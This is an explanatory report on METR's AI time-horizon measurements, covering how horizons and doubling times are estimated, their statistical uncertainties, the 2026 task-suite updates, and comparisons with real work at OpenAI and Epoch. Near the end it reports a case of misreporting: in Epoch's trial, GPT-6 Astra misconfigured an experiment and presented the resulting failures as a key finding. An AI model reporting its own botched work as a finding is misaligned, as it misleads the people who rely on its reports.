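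The curve also shows why METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 77% chance of solving each one-hour problem, so it should solve about 770 of the thousand. If we treated the set as one thousand-hour task, the same formula would predict a success rate of less than 1%. That prediction is wrong for the set because the problems are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

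METR applies the same rule to searching ten million words of text for a few facts, a task that many people or copies of a model could divide among themselves. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried.

### From one horizon to a trend

METR published the first results in March 2025, in the paper by Kwa and colleagues and a summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. How long a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR suggested that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together, which would explain why length matters so much.

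The paper became famous for its finding that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To calculate a doubling time, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line to the points.

A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, and both fitted the data much worse. A hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR doesn't fit a trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a trend that levels off also looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

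Time Horizon 1.1, the expanded suite of January 2026, had more than twice as many tasks that take eight hours or longer as the earlier suite. METR used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table gives five of the new horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
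|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by an hour and a quarter when METR re-estimated it on Time Horizon 1.1, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, with a small contribution from the move to the Inspect evaluation framework. Most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. But it makes little sense to compare one model's horizon on the original suite with another's on the new one.

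The revision also made the trend steeper, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested.

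Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in time horizon. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year if they double every seven months, and by a factor of 6.9 if they double every 4.3 months.

### Horizons above 16 hours

The new suite was almost too easy within weeks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding roughly 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote in March that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, though, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

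On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it used.

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time, and much longer ones. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and the agent completes 80% of them. The 50% point is then beyond the longest task, so the evaluator has to extrapolate the curve to estimate it. If the slope in the formula is 0.6, the horizon is 79 hours, but if it is 1.2, the horizon is 36 hours. The slope is hard to estimate when the agent fails so few tasks, and errors in the human times for one or two of the longest tasks can change it.

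A suite with this problem can still show that a new model is better than the old ones, or at least no worse, but not how much better.

METR also assesses the strongest models in other ways. When it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic in September 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A speedrun can still measure improvement when models already pass every task in a pass-or-fail suite, because a faster time is usually possible. However, its results aren't in human hours, so nobody can place them on the time-horizon chart. METR also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate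 AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR replaced the suite's longest tasks, which were too easy. The new version, TH2, has longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports results on TH2 for publicly available models.

The news site The Information reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working week presumably means about 40 hours, which would put the longest horizon near the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026.

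It is also close to what the January trend predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. At the trend's growth rate of 6.9 times a year, the horizon would reach 37 hours by November 2026.

The doubling time in the update is about 3.6 months, so horizons grow tenfold in a year. The original doubling time, published in March 2025, was seven months. Press accounts compare the update with an original figure of four months, but that figure comes from the January 2026 revision.

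There is good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2023 than they did before, but the November figure doesn't establish a further acceleration during 2026. The doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months each come from a different suite, and the first two cover different periods. In January, METR had also calculated a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models released since 2024 alone, which is shorter than the November figure.

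*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis it tested, while the individual horizons changed much more.

The new suite has longer tasks but weaker human baselines. Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, so when an agent completes a task listed as taking a person a week, often nobody has timed a person doing it. Timing three people on a month-long task would take three months of expert work and add one point to the chart.

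### Tasks that need judgement

Companies have made their models better at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a program can check the answers immediately. It is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because the researcher may not know for years whether she chose well and may never learn what the alternatives would have produced.

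This training suits any task with an automatic success test, so a time horizon could grow quickly while the same models improved slowly at everything else. METR added tasks to the November update to look for such a gap, choosing work that would matter if AI took over AI research.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

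The models had still improved. METR described those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". This judgment and the finding that no design was useful can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if it marks a design that a researcher would consider worth discussing, or if METR's staff didn't count borderline cases as useful.

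In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An evaluator can check a program by running tests, but she has to check these scores against the verdicts of people whose judgement she trusts, and those people may disagree with each other. The result matters for AI research because researchers constantly have to judge arguments before an experiment can settle them. A model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one might choose the wrong experiments, even if it runs them perfectly.

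Neither task produces a figure like "40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months". An evaluation that takes a person a week to design isn't necessarily harder to get right than one that takes a day. The hard part is seeing which question is worth asking. Human time may therefore be a poor scale for this kind of work, even if METR could measure it perfectly.

There are also few judgement tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, a researcher on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

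## How exact a time horizon is

An error can badly distort agents' time horizons and leave the doubling time of the trend almost unchanged, even though evaluators estimate both from the same data. Suppose three agents come out seven months apart with horizons of one, two and four hours. If METR then discovered that the listed human time for every task in its suite was twice as long as it should be, the horizons would drop to 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Each would still be double the one before, so the doubling time would still be seven months.

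If only the tasks longer than two hours had wrong times, correcting them would shorten the third horizon without changing the other two, so the doubling time would get longer. We therefore need to know how large each source of error is and whether it affects long tasks or strong agents more than other tasks or agents.

### Six estimates for one model

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon in many ways in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), and the table gives some of the results.

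| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for random errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for random errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

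All of these changes shorten the horizon, and the last brings it almost to the bottom of METR's interval. Barry found that most reasonable changes to the analysis shorten recent models' 50% horizons but keep them within their very wide intervals.

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs on each task, fits the curve, and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR included. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or a badly chosen curve.

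The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If a random draw leaves out a few of the tasks it failed, the fitted curve may not fall to a 50% success rate until 60 hours or more.

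Adding long tasks to the suite makes time horizon estimates more precise. On the original suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), one reader thought this too wide for any reliable conclusion. With more long tasks in the January 2026 suite, METR reduced the upper bound for that model from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

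Overlapping confidence intervals can make the difference between two agents look less certain than it is, because the agents attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to pick unusually easy tasks, both horizons would be too long, but the comparison between them would be less affected.

A time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, but leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by almost five hours. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Most of the work in RE-Bench is writing code that runs faster or scores better, and Opus 4.6 is strong at such work elsewhere too, so its scores are probably genuine.

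### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated the typical size of these errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an estimated and a measured time. About 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. If METR estimates that a task takes eight hours, the true figure could easily be from two to 32 hours.

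Random errors of this size don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose 20 tasks really take eight hours each, and the estimates for them range from two hours to 32. An agent that completes a task listed at 32 hours gets credit for a 32-hour task, even though the task really takes eight. Barry therefore expects the longest listed times and the horizons of the strongest models to be too long on the whole.

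Barry estimated the effect by adding more random errors to the human times, measuring how much the horizon grew, and projecting backwards to a suite with no errors. This shortens the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. The projection is uncertain, because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%. For the best models, he can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. In a simpler check, he treated every task listed at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

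The correction made little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. Random errors therefore mainly lengthen the newest models' horizons, which makes the doubling time look slightly shorter than it is. These errors may matter more in the November 2026 suite, because most of its human times are estimates.

An error that shifts all the human times in the same direction affects individual horizons more than random error does. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then really be anything from 1 hour 45 minutes to about nine hours. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

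The doubling time still changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every 4.3 months. If all horizons were too long by that factor, agents would reach week-long tasks about five months later than the chart shows. That delay is small for a ten-year forecast, but a 2.3-fold error is large for a company deciding whether today's agent can do a four-hour repair.

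METR leaves out failed human attempts, which causes an error in the other direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that baseliners had an incentive to drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, this adjustment and Barry's correction for random errors would largely offset each other.

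### The shape of the curve

METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent manages 90%, that result is extremely improbable under the curve, so the fitting program produces a flatter one. A flatter curve drops below 80% sooner and below 50% later, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

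Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered agent does better on short tasks and the same on the others, yet its 50% horizon is three hours shorter. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons described a similar problem with hard tasks. An agent that gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately.

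Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To see which worked best, he left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the agent's success on it from the rest. The most accurate method used a single slope for all models. So there is a good case that, on METR's own data, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is nearer 8 hours than 12.

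The 80% horizons are even less certain. Moss (2026) concludes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are off by a factor of ten.

The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made the curves too flat, because the penalty grew with the square of the slope. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

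Even the largest corrections, of about 20%, hardly affect the doubling time. A horizon of 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings above GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, and lowering the 12-hour figure by 20% removes only a third of a doubling.

### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

All the methods so far assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this second assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

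They first replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve could be steep in some places and flat in others, but it could never slope downward, and it had the same shape for every AI system.

Nguyen and Fithian's second method added item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard each exam question is from who answers it correctly. They estimated each task's difficulty from its human time, its family and which AI systems solved it. They also gave less weight to repeated runs, because an AI system had the same result in every run on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

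The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore not much harder for AI, on average, than one that takes 4 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two methods on task families they left out of the fit. On all twelve measures, both methods predicted success better than a version of METR's curve with one slope for all AI systems. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly models of the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the new methods give nearly the same horizons as METR's, so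 the flat stretch is little reason to distrust recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat stretch among tasks longer than those in the suite. People can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but most software projects that take months divide into pieces that take a few weeks or less. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on a project of almost any size, so its horizon could jump from 80 hours to thousands with little further improvement. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

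### What could change the doubling time

The doubling time may also be biased if the people who did METR's longer tasks work faster or slower than those who did its shorter ones. Suppose the people who did the ten-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The ten-hour tasks would take the slower group 20 hours. If the best horizon rose from one hour to ten over 15 months, it would seem to have doubled every 4.5 months, but by the slower group's standard it would have risen to 20 hours, doubling every 3.5 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without knowing who did which task, and has asked METR for the data.

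A well-measured doubling time also doesn't establish how the trend will continue. Moss fitted four different trends to METR's data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

The definition of a horizon also matters. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so once a model's success rate falls with task length about as slowly as theirs, a small improvement in the model can lengthen this horizon a lot. If many baseliners failed because they gave up when the pay wasn't worth it, the comparison makes the model look better than it is.

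### Whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress

Even exact horizons might not measure how much better one agent is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If I answer six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test and you answer four, I am probably better at maths than you, but not 50% better.

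Lewis applies the argument to Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719. He doesn't think anyone should believe that the step between these two versions was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Yet that would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon, since the gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 reached before it. Any exponential trend has the same consequence, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined.

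Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, but progress then no longer looks exponential. Lewis shows that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six more percentage points of METR's tasks, and that this percentage has risen roughly linearly, at a faster rate from 2024. The same results therefore look like steady or exponential growth depending on whether the vertical axis shows the percentage of tasks solved or the horizon.

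He suggests that the time horizon's exponential growth may come from how long people take on harder tasks. A child who hasn't memorized the times tables needs much longer than an adult to multiply small numbers, and an untrained adult might need weeks for a problem that a mathematics doctoral student solves in an afternoon. If the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, an AI that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

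Lewis also questions whether progress really sped up in 2024. The acceleration appears at about the point where models had solved the easiest quarter of the suite, mostly METR's very short software tasks, and moved on to longer ones. A long task requires many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability at each step can turn failure into success. The same rate of improvement would then produce a steeper line on the long tasks. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also arrived in 2024.

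If Lewis is right, researchers can still use horizons to rank agents, at least when the gaps are large, and to roughly compare a very large gap with a small one. They can also still predict how often an agent will succeed on tasks similar to those in the suite, because that prediction doesn't depend on a general scale of capability.

The best reply to Lewis starts from that last point. A commenter on his essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, says that temperature scales were also conventions, and that engineers look for measurements that predict the outcomes they need. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise expresses more confidence in measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity. Hours of human work are such a quantity. A company that wants to know when agents will complete half of its 40-hour repairs doesn't need to know whether going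 from 20 hours to 40 is as big an advance as going from 10 to 20.

Nguyen and Fithian's results support the stronger reply that the logarithm of the horizon does have equal steps in one sense. Their item-response method gives each AI system an ability score, and a one-point increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match.

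Lewis accepts that a model of this kind can have equal steps, but only if every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. Nguyen and Fithian assume this, but Lewis's explanation of the 2024 acceleration requires it to be false. One of the models Barry says he couldn't try lets tasks differ in this way. Even if the assumption holds, the equal steps are in the odds of completing tasks like METR's. That justifies saying that the length of software tasks agents can complete has grown exponentially, but not that AI capability in general has grown exponentially.

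## Do benchmark time horizons hold in real work?

Unlike most work, benchmark tasks have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and come with a test that a program can run. In the billing example, the evaluator tells the agent that some customers are paying twice, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works. At the company, the same job might begin with three angry emails. No test fully covers what the developer then has to do, which is to find out which customers the fault affects, ask the finance team what those customers should have paid, and write a repair that her colleagues are willing to maintain for years.

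An agent with a four-hour horizon might fail at most real four-hour jobs, in which case the horizon would overstate what it can do at work. The growth in horizons over time could also overstate progress if agents are improving quickly at tasks with automatic tests and slowly at everything else.

### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark supports no meaningful conclusions. He begins with five differences between benchmark tasks and real ones that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks punish a single mistake or require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

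Witkin thinks the human times are a bigger problem. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The 97 tasks from HCAST had only 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR paid by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so an average participant could earn more by working slowly. When METR watched recordings of 50 attempts, it found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

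Witkin's most important evidence comes from METR's own code, where METR's engineers fixed issues 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired to set baseline times. He writes that if Claude Opus 4.5 can complete a task that takes a baseliner five hours, an engineer with the right expertise might need only one.

METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs. If they are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. Witkin replies that the factor probably varies, because very short tasks can't get much shorter, while a specialist may save much more time on long ones. For example, a specialist might need 30 minutes for a task that takes a baseliner one hour, and one hour for a task that takes a baseliner ten hours. An agent whose horizon grows from one hour to ten in baseliners' time would then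 have gained 3.3 doublings by that measure, but only one in the specialist's time.

This is the best argument in the essay, since most of the others affect only the level. But a few issues from one organization's code can't establish whether the factor grows with task length. A commenter on the essay suggested that critics predict exactly how far the trend will carry over, so that researchers can check.

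### Messier tasks, other fields and human reviewers

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in their own data. They rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes by itself, and gave one point for each factor that applied. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

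Each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8%, after allowing for task length. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been the main result. That would have made the time horizons much shorter but changed their trend little, because success rose at a similar rate in both halves. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, though, so the test covers only part of the objection.

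In a July 2025 comparison of other fields, METR again found similar exponential trends at different levels. Horizons for agents operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew about as fast. Self-driving improved more slowly. The comparison covered only fields where somebody had already built a benchmark or kept a running count of failures, so it left out fields without any clear measure of success.

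Measured performance dropped most when people judged the work. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of its work ready to add to the projects without changes. The main fix often worked, but the documentation, the tests the model wrote or the quality of the code fell short. In March 2026, METR reported a similar exercise in which project maintainers reviewed work by stronger models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

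If reviewers rejected half of all passing work regardless of its length, an agent could never succeed more than 50% of the time, even on one-minute tasks, so it would have no 50% time horizon. Yet a person might make most of the rejected work usable by spending ten minutes adding documentation. Time horizons don't reflect this because a nearly finished repair counts as a failure, just as a useless one does.

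### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

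OpenAI had explained its approach in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and sessions whose outcome was uncertain were left out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, without timing anyone. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

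The internal figures share a weakness with exposure scores, because a rater has to judge both the result and how long a human would take. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also make agents look better than they are, because agents tend to be better at work that is easy to check. It's easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis was sensible.

The rule against intervention, by contrast, lowers the measured success rate. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, so counting those successes would have more than doubled the success rate for these tasks. Some of these people presumably corrected a serious mistake, but others may have told the agent where to find a file, which a benchmark would have included in its instructions. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research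 intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, even though agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. It could say this because it defines the intern as working under human direction.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

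With a difference that large, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the rate would be 52%. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI also found that agents' monitoring work grew notably between January and August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

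Agents can be valuable even when they often fail. A researcher who runs four at once can discard two bad results and still benefit from the other two. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, though, and the developers METR studied showed that people don't always know how much AI helps them.

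### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. METR's chart was unreliable above 16 hours for most of 2026, so forecasters estimated the horizons of newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Naam finds that, at 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The Google comparison uses data the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

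He also gives larger ratios, which are less informative. The estimated benchmark horizon for the best models on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they match each company's data with the models it used. If they rest on the same internal horizons, the benchmark estimate for those models is between six and seven hours.

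OpenAI's two October figures provide a rough check. We can place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, and draw METR's S-shaped curve through 46% and 35% at those lengths. The curve crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12 minutes. The 50% horizon is just outside the range of the data, but the 80% horizon is far less certain because it requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks.

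The 80% horizon also falls between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour and change the ratio from 33 to 80 or 13.

Converting the index into time horizons adds error. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Converting the overall scores into software horizons therefore puts the two models in the wrong order. But the gap remains when a measured horizon is used instead. The Information reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks of about a working week, which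 suggests a 50% horizon near 40 hours. That is 18 times the figure of 2 hours 13 minutes inside OpenAI, assuming that its researchers mostly used a model about as strong.

Impossible requests matter more for the 80% time horizon than for the 50% horizon. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run is slow when the cause is a faulty machine that the agent can't inspect. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, but real work includes them. If they make up 15% of all requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, compared with 59% to reach 50%.

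The table shows how much this could matter. The first row uses OpenAI's figures as they are, and the other two assume that some share of the requests in each group was impossible. The shares of 15% and 30% are invented for illustration.

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
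| 15% | 1 h 5 min | 3 h 31 min | 17 min | 34 min |
| 30% | 1 h 29 min | 5 h 39 min | 25 min | 1 h 17 min |

If 15% of requests were impossible, the October horizon at 80% success would double, and Naam's ratio would fall by about half. Even if 30% were impossible, which seems high for people who use agents every day, the benchmark estimate of six or seven hours would still be about five times too long. Impossible requests can explain much of the gap at 80% success, but probably not all of it.

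Researchers' choices about what to delegate could make the internal horizons either too long or too short. Researchers who know what agents are good at will keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, which raises the success rate. They may also give an agent a task it will probably fail because trying takes little effort, or fix easy problems themselves before they think of delegating, which would lower it. Benchmarks have an advantage over company records here because a fixed task suite avoids these choices.

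The two sides may also measure human time differently, which could explain more of the gap than any of the replies so far. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably closer to the time of a researcher who knows the company's code. If newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as they were on METR's code, then 2 hours 13 minutes of an insider's work would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, and the top of that range matches the benchmark's 40 hours. At 80% success, Naam's 12 minutes becomes 1 to 3.6 hours, still below the benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours.

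Naam is right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of task a company can safely delegate, if the company measures tasks in its own employees' hours. But his ratio doesn't show that the benchmark measured the agents wrongly, since much of the difference could come from whose hours are counted. Researchers could settle this by timing both insiders and newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks.

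Naam also considers whether Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and complains that it has not released comparable data. Anthropic does publish a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Nobody can convert this share into a time horizon, so a test that gives every company's models the same real work is more useful here.

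### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI gave leading models some of its employees' regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of a task's requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

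An automatic test can miss errors that would mislead a reader. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code had run and the report was complete, but the finding was false. In general, the models being assessed did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement or picking up a style from examples. METR found much the same in November, when its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

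Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap gives some support to the idea that companies differ, and is another reason to distrust horizons converted from the index.

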